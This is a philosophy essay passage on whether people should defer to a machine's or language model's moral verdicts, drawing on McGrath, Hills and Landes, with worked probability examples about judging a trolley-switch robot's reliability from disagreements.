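Even if a machine were reliable, there might be something wrong with simply adopting its moral views. McGrath gives the example of a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat but believes it is immoral because his wife says so. This seems odd, although it wouldn't seem odd for him to turn left because she has a better sense of direction. McGrath calls this *pure moral deference*, since he relies on her moral judgment and not on her knowledge of, say, factory farming. She thinks such deference can in principle provide knowledge, and that the main difficulty is identifying someone who deserves it. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* instead argues that the deference seems odd because deferring to a peer about anything is suspicious.

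Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses other explanations, including that deference may damage your character and that you should try to gain and use moral understanding instead. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* summarises Hills's account of moral understanding as a set of abilities to give and follow moral explanations and draw moral conclusions. A woman who merely copied the robot's verdict at the switch might not be able to explain it or work out what to do at the chute. According to *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Hills thinks a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and does not just have access to one.

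*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that the account of understanding is too narrow, partly because it cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that testimony gives us at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that relying on reliable testimony is therefore bad or that disregarding it would be better. This reply is persuasive when time is short. If the woman had ten seconds at the switch and good evidence that the robot was reliable, she could follow its advice and try to understand it afterwards.

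The lack of any agreed check on moral verdicts is a stronger reason not to defer to a language model than its lack of concern for truth. Landes and colleagues think such deference is particularly inappropriate because the model produces text from statistical patterns, without any concern for truth. That can't be the whole objection, since a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rightly rely on one because they can check it against others.

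As Landes and colleagues also argue, a person can assess the reasons in a reply without trusting its source. If the robot defends leaving the switch alone, the woman can consider the argument on its merits. She should still look for arguments on the other side, because a system that can argue well for either option may have given her the arguments for only one.

### What disagreement reveals about trustworthiness

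The woman can learn little about the robot's competence from one disagreement. Suppose she knows that she is right 80% of the time, and thinks it equally likely that the robot is right 80% or 60% of the time. She would expect to disagree with the better robot in 32% of cases and with the worse one in 44%. After one disagreement, the probability that the robot is the worse one rises from 50% to 58% (0.44 / 0.76).

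Even this small change depends on her knowing her own reliability. If she is just as uncertain about herself, the disagreement counts equally against both of them. A longer series of disagreements would not help her decide who is the better judge, for the same reason that the friends at the racecourse cannot tell who is better by comparing their answers.

A series of decisions can, however, show what the robot prioritizes. Suppose a person starts with no idea how often it refuses to sacrifice one person for several, then sees it refuse in all eight cases she observes. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, puts the probability that it will refuse in a ninth similar case at (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%. If it had refused in only four of the eight, the estimate would be 50%, and she could not predict which choice it would make.

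In some cases, preventing a sacrifice should require the robot to act, such as by stopping a repairman who is about to divert the train. Otherwise, a robot that refuses to sacrifice someone may just be reluctant to intervene.

After such a series of decisions, she could reasonably trust the robot more than she did after the first, at least to be predictable and consistent, even though she disagreed with every one. She would also know the limits of that trust, so she might let it inspect the rails and run trains on empty track, but not leave it in charge of a switch where she would want it to sacrifice someone.
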